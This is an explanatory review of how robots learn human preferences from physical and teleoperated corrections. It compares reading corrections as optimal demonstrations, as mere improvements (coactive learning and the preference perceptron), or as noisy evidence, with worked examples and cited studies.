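# Corrections to robots as local improvements rather than optimal demonstrations

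## What a correction is and three ways to read it

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot works out what a person wants from the changes that person makes to its behaviour while it is working. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that brings a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table, but carries it higher above the table than the person sitting there would like. Suppose the arm carries the mug 60 centimetres above the table, and the person pushes it down to about 40 centimetres and lets go. The robot could conclude that 40 centimetres is the right height, that lower is better and 40 is just where the push ended, or only that something about the old path was probably wrong.

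For a long time, engineers usually didn't treat a push as information. They built arms that yield to a push for safety, most often using impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper centred on its planned path. When the person lets go, the arm returns to that path, and the mug goes back up to 60 centimetres. Losey and colleagues object that people mostly push a robot on purpose, because they think it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about how the rest of the task should go. Such a push is a correction, which is a change a person makes to a robot's behaviour, by force or in words, in response to what the robot is doing.

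### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the path of states (joint positions, and the positions of things nearby) that a robot plans or follows over a task. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as its height above the table, the tilt of the cup or the length of the path. A reward function gives each trajectory a score that stands for what the person wants, and in most of this work it is a weighted sum of the features:

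$$R(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here ξ is the trajectory, each φ is a feature, and each θ is the weight that sets how much its feature counts. The usual assumption is that the robot has the right list of features from the start and that only the person knows the weights. The robot then plans by picking the trajectory with the highest reward under its current estimate of the weights.

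A wrong weight can lead a robot to choose the wrong path. In an invented example, height and path length are the only features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A high path scores 0.8 on height and 0.3 on length. A lower path, which has to bend around a vase, scores 0.4 and 0.5. If the robot starts with weights of 0 on height and −1 on length, the weighted total is −0.3 for the high path and −0.5 for the low one, so it carries the mug high. The person's weights are −1 and −1, which give −1.1 for the high path and −0.9 for the low one, so the person prefers the low path. The robot measures both features correctly but chooses the worse path because it has not learned that height matters.

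The corrected trajectory is the robot's original trajectory with the person's correction applied. Turning a brief force into a whole path takes a further step, described later. A robot could memorise the corrected trajectory and repeat it. Learning the weights is more ambitious and more useful because, as Losey and colleagues point out, a robot that has learned from a push to stay closer to one table will stay closer to the next one too.

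### How a correction differs from a demonstration

A demonstration is behaviour a person supplies as an example of how to do a task. With a robot arm, the person often leads the limp arm by hand from start to finish. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes demonstrations from corrections by who is controlling the robot. During a demonstration, the robot is passive throughout and stores one complete trajectory. During a correction, the robot is attempting the task by itself and the person alters a snippet of the motion, so the robot stores what it was doing paired with what the person changed.

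The starting point matters because pushing takes effort. Losey and colleagues model a person who wants a high reward but also wants to limit effort, which grows with the square of the distance between the original and the corrected trajectory. If each centimetre of lowering is worth *g* to the person, and the effort of lowering the arm by *d* centimetres subtracts λ*d*², then the total, *gd* − λ*d*², is greatest at *d* = *g*/(2λ). Doubling λ halves the length of the push, even though what the person wants hasn't changed. So someone who makes no mistakes can stop at 40 centimetres while preferring 20, and their corrected trajectory looks the same as that of someone who stops at 40 because 40 is fine.

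Other corrections stop short because a person cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries. The person can attend to only one arm at a time, and pushing that arm away from an obstacle brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. Taken alone, the push seems to show that the person wants the bag squeezed, but their next push corrects the problem.

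A correction also carries information that a demonstration lacks. People usually demonstrate a task because someone asked them to, but they correct a robot because they decided it needed correcting. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the moment of that decision helps a robot infer the person's goal. The timing helped when the robot had to guess from the onset of the push, but added little once the robot could see where the push ended.

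### Choosing from a set of alternatives

To learn from any of this, a robot needs a model of how what people want leads to what they do. The most widely used one treats a person's behaviour as a noisy choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it covers a surprising range of human behaviour, from full demonstrations to switching the robot off. It has two ingredients. One is the set of alternatives, meaning the behaviours the person is assumed to have chosen from. The other is a rule that translates each option into a robot trajectory, since a shove or a sentence has no reward of its own and a trajectory does. The probability that the person picks option *c* is then

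$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

where *R*(*c*) is the reward of the trajectory that option *c* leads to, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole set of alternatives.

Beta measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in reward by 1, a person with a beta of 0 chooses between them at random. At a beta of 1 they pick the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and at 5 more than 99 per cent. As beta goes to infinity, the choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in the set.

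Jeon and colleagues give a reasonable argument for this formula. They assume a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best available by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula above is the one that assumes nothing else about the person (technically, the one with maximum entropy). The bigger the shortfall, the lower the beta. This makes the formula a sensible default, but it doesn't show that real people's errors follow the formula. A person who always errs in the same direction will violate it.

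The robot uses the model to infer the weights from the observed choice. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of that choice under each candidate set of weights by the prior probability of those weights to get an updated estimate. The result depends on which alternatives the model's denominator includes. Suppose a person's ideal height is 20 centimetres and they push the robot from 60 to 40. If the alternatives are all possible heights, 40 is a poor choice for that person, so the robot lowers the probability that 20 is the ideal. If the only alternative is staying at 60, the push is what that person would be expected to do, so it gives the robot no reason to lower that probability.

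A robot also learns nothing about a feature that is the same in all the alternatives. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. From a demonstration, the robot learns both to avoid the rug and to reach the goal, because some of the paths the person could have shown never reach the goal. It learns only about the rug from a correction, because every corrected path ends at the goal.

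Nobody observes the set of alternatives, so the robot's designer has to guess it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the guess is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In simulated grid worlds, wrong guesses were often harmless, with a median loss of reward of zero for each kind of error tested. At worst, though, the robot's estimate moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

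One of their cases closely resembles the half-lowered mug. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered others, including one that avoided the lava. That route was the best option, and the robot inferred that the person had rejected it when they had never considered it. As a result, the robot's estimate of the weights was badly wrong and it planned a worse route. A person who can comfortably push a robot's arm down only 20 centimetres is in much the same position if the robot assumes they could have chosen any height.

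### The three readings

Wang and colleagues say that most work on corrections treats a correction either as a new demonstration or as a preference for the corrected trajectory over the original. Both readings apply the choice model, but with different sets of alternatives. The third reading concerns how far to trust the choice.

**A correction as a demonstration.** On this reading, noise aside, the corrected trajectory has at least as high a reward as any other trajectory the robot could have followed. So 40 centimetres is the right height, and the robot should count both 60 and 20 as worse. For physical corrections, Jeon and colleagues use a slightly narrower set of options, which contains all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. Later work has sometimes widened the set again. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, uses the differences between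 the robot's trajectory and every other trajectory. Adding these differences to the robot's trajectory gives the set of all trajectories, as for a demonstration.

**A correction can be read as an improvement.** The robot then assumes only that the corrected trajectory is better than the original. Forty centimetres is better than 60, but 20 might be better still. This is a much weaker assumption than treating the correction as optimal. When the reward is a weighted sum, one noise-free comparison rules out only the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues built a learner on this assumption in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013). The user only has to make the current trajectory slightly better and never has to show the robot the best one. Wang and Fitzgerald present a recent version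 in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), using 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm. They compare each correction with what the robot was about to do from that moment on, and note that the corrected motion may be no more than an acceptable recovery.

Mehta and Losey's approach is somewhere between these two. Their robot compares the person's input with slightly distorted copies of it, so the correction has to be better than those copies but not necessarily better than every possible correction.

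**A correction as uncertain, unfinished evidence.** A correction is a noisy and partial sign of what the person wants, and the robot has to estimate how reliable it is. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop near a table. The push also moves the arm away from the table, so a robot that keeps only its best estimate of what the person wants will avoid both. But the person may be happy for the coffee to cross the table. A robot that also tracked its uncertainty would be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop can also lengthen its path and change its posture, and that a learner can fit the correction perfectly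 while picking the wrong explanation.

On this reading, reliability is something to measure. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated beta by asking people to give feedback towards a goal the robot already knew, then finding the value that best explained their feedback. They also found that overestimating beta is worse than underestimating it. If the person's choice was suboptimal, the probability the model assigns to it under the true weights shrinks exponentially as the assumed beta rises, so a robot that sets beta too high can wrongly rule out the true weights. Setting beta too low mostly makes the robot slower to settle on an answer. Their tests covered demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, so applying the result to physical pushes is an inference, though the algebra holds for any choice the formula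 describes.

This third reading can be combined with either of the others, so the literature is harder to sort than the labels suggest. Losey and O'Malley call a correction a "noisy improvement", but their learner's equations follow the demonstration reading with random error added: they assume that the person was aiming for the best possible trajectory and missed by a random amount.

The three readings differ on whether the point where a person stops pushing is evidence about the best place for the robot to be, and on whether the person meant every change the push produced. Both issues rest on further questions about whether the robot can represent what the person had in mind, what a correction in words adds to a push, and whether people's corrections actually improve the robot's behaviour.

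## The case for reading a correction as a demonstration

The simplest thing a robot can do with a correction is copy it. It stores what it observed together with what the person did, and trains on the pair to do the same next time. This doesn't require knowing what the robot would have done without the person, listing the features the person cares about, or modelling how much effort a push takes. The pair is ordinary training data, so any imitation learner (a program that trains a robot to reproduce demonstrated behaviour) can use it.

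Researchers gained these advantages over time. Early versions still needed features, and later ones dropped them only when robots began to learn actions directly.

### Copying a corrected path

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted an outdoor robot to plan routes the way a person would. Engineers usually set by hand how much the planner should mind a slope or a patch of vegetation. Ratliff and colleagues learned those weights from example routes, by requiring each example to beat every other route by a margin:

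$$w \cdot f(y^*) \ \ge\ w \cdot f(y) + L(y) \quad \text{for every route } y$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, *f* gives the features of a route, and *y*\* is the example. *L*(*y*) measures how much route *y* differs from the example, for instance by counting the places it visits that the example does not. The example must therefore outscore very different routes by a larger margin. Often no weights can satisfy every requirement, so the method allows violations at a penalty. In training, the robot finds the route that most violates the requirement under its current weights, then shifts the weights towards the example's features and away from that route's.

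In one version of the method, the robot works through one map after another. On each map it proposes a route, then sees either the correct route or a person's corrections to its proposal. Ratliff and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable, which is the strictest form of the demonstration reading. If a person pushes the mug from 60 centimetres down to 40, then 40 has to beat 20 by the same margin as it beats 60. In return, the method guarantees that if some set of weights meets the requirement on every map, the robot's total departure from the person's routes over *n* maps grows no faster than roughly √(*n* ln *n*), so the average departure per map shrinks towards zero.

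In one study of teaching by hand, people's corrections became demonstrations. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) used a humanoid robot that stored a skill as a few keyframes, which are arm poses that the robot joins into a smooth movement. People could step through the keyframes by voice command, move the arm to a better pose, and play the result back. With another command, they could add the edited skill to the training set, and the learner used it exactly like a demonstration made from scratch. Twenty-two people started from a skill with a small fault, such as a fingertip that missed its target by a few centimetres, and 14 ended with a fully successful skill. Only 10 of the same people did so when they had to supply the first version themselves. Everyone did the repair task last, so practice may explain part of the difference.

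This procedure is unusually well suited to reading a correction as a demonstration, because the person can watch the whole corrected skill before approving it. It's reasonable to assume they are content with all of it, including the poses they didn't change.

### Why the robot's own mistakes are good places to learn

Most recent work trains a policy, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which fits the policy to the actions in a person's demonstrations and needs no features or rewards. But a good demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so the data contain few examples of how to recover.

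*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a policy's mistakes in copying an expert can add to the cost of a task. Suppose the task lasts *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits. One wrong action can take the robot somewhere the expert never went. The training data don't cover what to do there, so the policy may go wrong at every remaining step. Since there are about *T* chances to make the first error, and that error can affect up to *T* steps, the extra cost can reach *T*²ε.

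Now suppose the policy has the same error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Running the policy for eleven steps instead of ten before the expert takes over replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the policy's. On average over the task, the policy's action is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action adds at most *u*. Summing over all *T* steps gives an extra cost of at most *uT*ε. For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first bound is 10. If an expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 5, the second is 0.5. The advantage disappears if mistakes can't be repaired, because *u* can then be as large as *T*.

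So the policy needs labels (records of the right action) for the situations it reaches by its own actions. Ross and colleagues collect them with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with behaviour cloning. Then the robot runs its policy, the expert labels each situation the robot reached, and the robot retrains on all the data so far. This cycle repeats, and the robot finally keeps the policy that performs best.

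One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. With behaviour cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. A second test, on a Mario game, shows why DAgger helps. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do when standing right up against one, and it often got stuck there. Once the training data included those moments, the policy learned to get free.

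DAgger uses the situation that the robot's action led to, but not the action itself. A correction read this way gives the action to take in that situation, and the robot can learn it without comparing it to any other action.

### Taking over the controls

People find it hard to supply the labels DAgger needs. In the simplest form of DAgger, a person keeps giving the right action while the policy drives, so they never feel the effect of their choices. In other versions, the robot carries out the person's action with some probability at each step, and the policy's action otherwise. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this switching feels like a lag in the controls and that people respond by overcorrecting. The robot then learns from steering that the driver would not produce in an ordinary car.

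The alternative is the takeover, a correction in which a person temporarily takes control from a running policy. The driver watches the car, takes the wheel when they judge its position unsafe, steers it back to safety alone, and presses a button to return control. The car trains only on what the driver did while in control.

Kelly and colleagues compared learning from takeovers with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Each method started from the same 10,000 labelled actions and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a trial with a real car and simulated obstacles, the policy trained on takeovers had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the behaviour-cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The trial used only five obstacle layouts,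 and Kelly and colleagues present the results as encouraging rather than conclusive. In their simulations, learning from takeovers was also faster and steadier.

A takeover is also a more believable demonstration than a push. The driver isn't working against the car, so they have no reason to stop halfway to save effort. By the time the driver reacts, the car may already be near the edge of the road, where a perfect drive would never have gone. But the robot copies only what the driver did next, and this requires assuming only that the driver recovered well from a bad position, not that the whole drive was the best possible. I think this is the best argument for the demonstration reading, because it separates the quality of the recovery from the quality of the whole path.

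The theorem doesn't fully apply, though, because it requires labels for the states the policy visits, and the driver provides them only when taking over.

### Extending a push to a whole trajectory

A brief push gives the robot much less information than a takeover does, because it shows only where one point of the path should be. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, treat the push as a partial demonstration. They assume the person has a whole trajectory in mind, and the robot has to infer the rest of it before it learns anything.

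Their robot looks for the smallest change to its original trajectory ξ that passes through the corrected point and keeps the same start and end. It chooses the new trajectory ξ̄ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar\xi - \xi)^\top A\,(\bar\xi - \xi)$$

The matrix *A* determines what counts as a small change to the path. If *A* is the identity matrix, the robot adds up the squared changes at each point, so the smallest change that fits the correction moves only the corrected point. Jain and colleagues had interpreted corrections this way. Another choice of *A* penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring points, which spreads the correction smoothly along the path.

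Suppose a mug's path has five points, all at a height of 60 centimetres, and a person moves the middle one to 40. Changing only that point gives heights of 60, 60, 40, 60 and 60, a sudden dip that nobody is likely to want. Lowering its neighbours as well gives 60, 50, 40, 50 and 60. This reduces the average height by 8 centimetres instead of 4, which gives the robot a stronger signal that height matters.

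The robot then updates its weights in proportion to the difference in features between the extended trajectory and the original. Zhang and Dragan note that Maximum Margin Planning uses the same rule when it learns online from demonstrations. But the rule also works under the weaker assumption that the corrected trajectory is better than the original, and their formal problem requires only that. They take the idea of a complete intended trajectory from the demonstration reading. Their approach is somewhat less simple than that reading because the robot needs both features and its original path.

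In simulation, spreading the correction widely worked best in simple scenes. In cluttered scenes it could mislead the robot, because a wide change also moves the path relative to objects the person wasn't thinking about, and the robot draws conclusions about those objects too. Zhang and Dragan then asked 26 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup, aiming to keep it low, over the table and away from a laptop. Smooth spreading led to lower-cost trajectories than moving a single point, though the difference was only marginally significant in one of the two set-ups. Participants also said the smoothly extended trajectories were closer to what they had in mind.

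The design of both tests favours reading a correction as a demonstration. The simulated person always moved a point to exactly its best position, and the researchers showed the human participants the best trajectory before they began. The results are good evidence about how to fill in an intended trajectory when the person has one, but they don't show that someone who nudges a robot arm at home has a complete trajectory in mind.

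### Takeovers in current robots

Training a robot policy to copy human takeovers is now a common way to improve it, and the gains can be large. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a two-armed robot whose policy predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. The system compares each proposed sequence and the camera images with moments from the training data. It gives control to a human operator when the match is poor twice in a row, and returns control to the policy once the policy's proposals match the data again.

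The learning step is standard behaviour cloning on the operator's segments, mixed with the earlier data. Each task began with 30 demonstrations, and each of two rounds added the operator's segments from five successful runs. The results below are averages over seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box, with 25 unassisted test runs per task.

| Training data | Mean success | Extra human control per task |
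|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Plus ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | about 466 seconds |
| Plus two rounds of takeovers that the operator started and ended | 68.6% | about 180 seconds |
| Plus two rounds of takeovers that the system started and ended | 80.0% | about 123 seconds |

The last row shows a gain of 49.1 percentage points over the original policy, using about a quarter of the human time that the extra demonstrations took. The argument about compounding errors would predict this, because a few seconds of recovery from the robot's own mistakes should help more than another complete performance without any recovery. Tang and Zhi also tried three ways of generating actions on a longer task, packing two towels in a box. After three rounds, success rose from around 30 per cent to between 80 and 92 per cent with all three, which supports the claim that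 almost any imitation learner can be trained by copying corrections.

Tang and Zhi had the robot copy only the parts of a corrected run where the operator was in control. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-UMI*, compared that choice with copying the whole run, including the parts the policy controlled. Their mobile two-armed robot had to fold a cardboard box and put a jacket on a hanger. It first learned from recordings of people doing the tasks while wearing grippers that matched its own. Those recordings captured movement but not force, and the first policy averaged only 6.8 per cent on a score for progress through the stages of each task.

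An operator then corrected the policy as it ran, and the team collected 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds. Training on whole runs raised the score to 50.7 per cent after the first round and 79.8 per cent after the second, compared with 47.3 and 69.8 per cent when training only on the segments where the operator took over. The takeovers alone gave most of the improvement, but including the rest of each run added 10 points by the second round.

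That gap is hard to interpret. Copying a whole run assumes that whatever the operator let pass was good enough to repeat, which is plausible when the run succeeded. But whole runs also contain more data, and both policies learned from the same set of runs, so in the second round at least one of them was learning from corrections to another policy's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the whole robot runs without the original human recordings, and it reached 73.4 per cent. By then the corrected runs were almost sufficient as demonstrations on their own, although the operator could hardly have collected them without a first policy to correct.

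### When copying is the right choice

The successes have much in common, including the high degree of control the person had. A driver holding the wheel can put the car where they want it, whereas someone pushing a moving robot arm may stop early to save effort. In some experiments with pushes, copying the correction has done worse than interpretations that assume less about it. Control was nearly complete in Pixel-UMI, where the operator directed the robot's hands and a controller set the rest of its posture, partly from the policy's own predictions.

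The operator also has to be good at doing the task through the robot's controls, which is a different skill from doing it directly. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, say that DAgger is very effective when a person can name the right action without error, but that even experts can struggle to do so. They cite a study of assembly work in which people's skill with their own hands was almost unrelated to their skill at guiding a robot arm. Timing matters too, because people sometimes take over late or when they don't need to. Kelly and colleagues advise against using their method where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

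Finally, the person has to finish the correction. Kelly's drivers kept the wheel until the car was safe, and both 2026 systems trained only on corrections from runs in which the robot went on to complete the task. That filter removes many bad corrections. It doesn't separate good recoveries from the best ones, but for folding a towel or closing a box, a recovery that leads to success is usually worth repeating. When the correction is to the height of a mug, the task succeeds at 20, 40 and 60 centimetres, so success doesn't show which height the person prefers.

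## The case for reading a correction as an improvement

A push from 60 centimetres to 40 shows that the person prefers 40 to 60, and reading the correction as an improvement assumes nothing more. People only need to make the trajectory better, but the robot may learn very little from each correction. If it only ever receives slightly better trajectories, it might approach the right behaviour slowly for ever, or settle well short of it.

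### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that this need not happen. In their set-up, called coactive learning, the system faces a new situation each round and proposes an answer, and the user returns a better one, though not necessarily the best. Their main examples were search engines and film recommendations, but they expected the idea to suit personal robots too.

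In round *t*, the robot proposes a trajectory *y*ₜ and the person returns a corrected trajectory ȳₜ. The best trajectory available is *y*ₜ\*. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, *U*(*y*) = *w*\* · φ(*y*), where *w*\* stands for the person's true weights. The robot's regret in a round is *U*(*y*ₜ\*) − *U*(*y*ₜ), the reward lost by following its own trajectory instead of the best one. The aim is to shrink the average regret, even though the robot never observes a value of *U* or sees the best trajectory.

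That is impossible if corrections can be arbitrarily feeble, so Shivaswamy and Joachims measure how much a correction achieves. Feedback is alpha-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap in reward between the robot's behaviour and the best one, with an allowance for exceptions:

$$U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t) \ \ge\ \alpha\,\bigl(U(y_t^*) - U(y_t)\bigr) - s_t$$

The fraction α is between 0 and 1 and is the same in every round. The slack *s*ₜ is how far the correction in round *t* falls short of that standard, and it is never negative. If the slack is always zero, the feedback is strictly α-informative.

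Suppose the person's ideal height for the mug is 20 centimetres, and each centimetre away from it lowers the reward by one unit. At 60 centimetres, the reward is 40 units below the best. A push down to 40 centimetres raises the reward by 20 units, which fits an α of 0.5. A smaller push, to 56 centimetres, raises it by only 4, which fits an α of 0.1. If the person slips and the arm ends up at 65 centimetres, the reward falls by 5, whereas an α of 0.5 required it to rise by 20, so the slack is 25.

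With enough slack, any behaviour at all fits the definition. It therefore assumes nothing about people until someone says how much slack they need.

### The preference perceptron

The learning rule is about as simple as a rule can be. The preference perceptron starts with every weight at zero. In each round the robot plans the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights *w*ₜ, receives the correction, and shifts the weights by the difference in features:

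$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(\bar y_t) - \phi(y_t)$$

The two paths introduced earlier illustrate the rule. The high path has feature values of 0.8 for height and 0.3 for length, and the low path has 0.4 and 0.5. The robot's weights are 0 on height and −1 on length, so it takes the high path, and the person moves it to the low one. The correction changes the features by −0.4 on height and +0.2 on length. Adding these changes to the weights gives −0.4 and −0.8, and both paths now have a total score of −0.56. If the robot then chooses the high path and the person corrects it again, the weights become −0.8 and −0.6. The low path now scores −0.62, higher than the high path's −0.82.

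The robot's weights never matched the person's, which were −1 and −1, but the robot only needed weights that ranked the paths correctly. Later work derived the same update from a model of physical pushes. A Kalman filter can replace this update when the robot also has to track its uncertainty.

### Why small improvements are enough

The length of the robot's weight vector and its agreement with the person's true weights grow at different speeds, and the proof compares them. Let Δₜ be the feature difference φ(ȳₜ) − φ(*y*ₜ), and let *R* be the maximum length of a trajectory's feature vector.

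Start with the length. Expanding the square of the update gives

$$|w_{t+1}|^2 = |w_t|^2 + 2\,w_t\cdot\Delta_t + |\Delta_t|^2$$

The middle term cannot be positive. The robot chose *y*ₜ because it scored highest under *w*ₜ, so the corrected trajectory scores no higher under those weights. The last term is at most 4*R*², because two vectors of length *R* can differ by at most 2*R*. So the squared length grows by at most 4*R*² per round, and after *T* rounds

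$$|w_{T+1}| \le 2R\sqrt{T}$$

Now take the agreement with the true weights. The final weights are the sum of all the feature differences, so their product with *w*\* adds up what every correction gained:

$$w_{T+1}\cdot w^* = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\cdot w^* = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t)\bigr)$$

The product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Putting the two results together limits the total gain:

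$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t)\bigr) \le 2R\,|w^*|\sqrt{T}$$

This is the heart of the argument. Over *T* rounds, people can improve on the robot by a total that grows only with √*T*, so the room for improvement in an average round must shrink. Alpha-informative feedback then turns a limit on improvement into a limit on regret. By definition, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Substituting that and dividing by α*T* gives

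$$\text{average regret} \ \le\ \frac{2R\,|w^*|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

The robot doesn't need to know α or the slack, because both appear only in the analysis. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that the same bound holds for expected regret if corrections are α-informative on average over the person's possible responses, even if an occasional push is bad.

With *R* = |*w*\*| = 1, no slack and 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is 0.04 when α is 0.5 and 0.2 when α is 0.1. Regret in a single round can be at most 2, so these bounds are 2 and 10 per cent of the worst case. After 100 rounds, they are 0.4 and 2, and the second is uninformative because it equals the worst case. Nobody will correct a household robot 10,000 times. The theorem shows that even weak corrections eventually bring average regret towards zero, but it doesn't guarantee low regret after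 a practical number of corrections.

The guarantee weakens when people stop correcting small errors. Suppose someone leaves the mug alone once it is within 2 centimetres of the ideal. If α is 0.5, each round in which the mug is 2 centimetres off adds a slack of 1, which becomes 2 units of regret when divided by α. The bound then levels off at 2 centimetres, the largest error the person tolerates.

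### Would optimal corrections help?

Reading corrections as demonstrations would set α to 1 and improve the bound by a factor of 1/α, but it would not change the dependence on *T*. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no learner can improve on that dependence in general, using a case where every correction is perfect.

Each of the *T* rounds in the construction depends on a feature that has never mattered before. The robot has to choose +1 or −1 for that feature, with no evidence from earlier rounds about which is right. For any sequence of choices, some set of true weights, each of size 1/√*T*, makes every choice wrong. The regret is then 2/√*T* in every round, which equals the perceptron's upper bound for α = 1. With 10,000 rounds, both are 0.02.

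But the example needs 10,000 features for 10,000 rounds, while a robot arm might have five. More recent work has shown that faster learning is possible with a fixed list of features.

### The evidence behind the assumption

A theorem about alpha-informative feedback is useful only if people's feedback improves on what they were given. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with records from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. They built a "corrected" ranking by taking the first list of results a student saw for a question and moving to the top every result the student clicked while working on that question. Five assessors judged how relevant the results were.

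The corrected ranking was better than the original on about 60 per cent of queries and worse on about 10 per cent. On most of the rest the two rankings were identical, usually because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Some students had unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse order, or with the first two results swapped, and their clicks still gave reliable improvements. Feedback has to remain useful as a learner's proposals change, because they start out poor and get better.

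The study supports the direction of the comparison but doesn't estimate α. Its setting is also very different from robotics. Clicking on a result changes nothing else on the page, whereas pushing a robot's arm down may also tilt the cup.

Shivaswamy and Joachims then varied α in simulation, using a public set of search queries. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 raised the regret by much less than the tenfold increase the bound allows. A simulated user who had to close at least a tenth of the gap often closed far more, so the bound is loose for people who sometimes do better than their minimum.

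### Training two robots by small improvements

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, extended the 2013 trajectory learner and tested it on two robots, Baxter at a mock grocery checkout and PR2 in a household. Users could improve a trajectory in three ways:

- **Re-ranking.** A touch screen shows the robot's candidate trajectories in order of score, and the user taps the first one that is better than the top one.
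- **Moving the arm.** The arm supports its own weight, so it feels light, and the user moves one point of the planned path to a better place.
- **Dragging a point on a screen.** PR2 had no such light mode, so its users corrected the path in a simulator.

Users watched the planned motion in a simulator before deciding how to respond, so they had time to think, which a person pushing a moving arm does not have.

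The features covered much more than height and length. Some described how close the carried object came to other objects, grouping objects by properties such as whether they were sharp, fragile, liquid or electronic. A correction that moved a glass of water away from a laptop could therefore affect how the robot carried any liquid near any electronic device. Another 75 features described the arm's posture, the object's tilt and wobble, and its distance from nearby surfaces.

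Jain and colleagues had experts rate 1,300 trajectories from 16 checkout tasks and 2,100 from 35 household tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of the robot's first choice as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. The learners had no earlier training.

| How the robot chose | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
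| Following hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learning, with each correction treated as the best trajectory | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Learning, with each correction treated as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third row is an online version of Maximum Margin Planning. Jain and colleagues chose one of its settings in hindsight, which favored it, but it still did badly. They attribute this to an accumulation of contradictory examples, because the learner treats each correction as the best trajectory and most corrections aren't. Part of the gap may come from how the two learners train rather than how they interpret a correction. Maximum Margin Planning retrained from scratch on all past feedback in every round, whereas the perceptron took one small step.

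Weaker feedback slowed learning, as the theory predicts. The robot still learned when users chose among five random trajectories, but more slowly than when they chose among its five best.

In the user study, five people trained Baxter and two trained PR2 on ten tasks of increasing difficulty, stopping when they were satisfied. Training Baxter on a task took about 5.5 minutes on average. Users typically gave three re-rankings and two corrections by hand, and they relied more on hand corrections as tasks got harder. After about five pieces of feedback, the robot's trajectories were better than those of a learner that was trained on the experts' ratings but received no feedback on the new task. The Baxter users rated their own results between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average.

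This is good evidence that the method is practical, but the sample was only seven people, and letting them decide when to stop favored the method. More than half of the feedback was also re-ranking, where an improvement is almost guaranteed because the user sees a complete trajectory before picking it. Moving a single point by hand may not improve the whole path, and the study did not measure whether it did.

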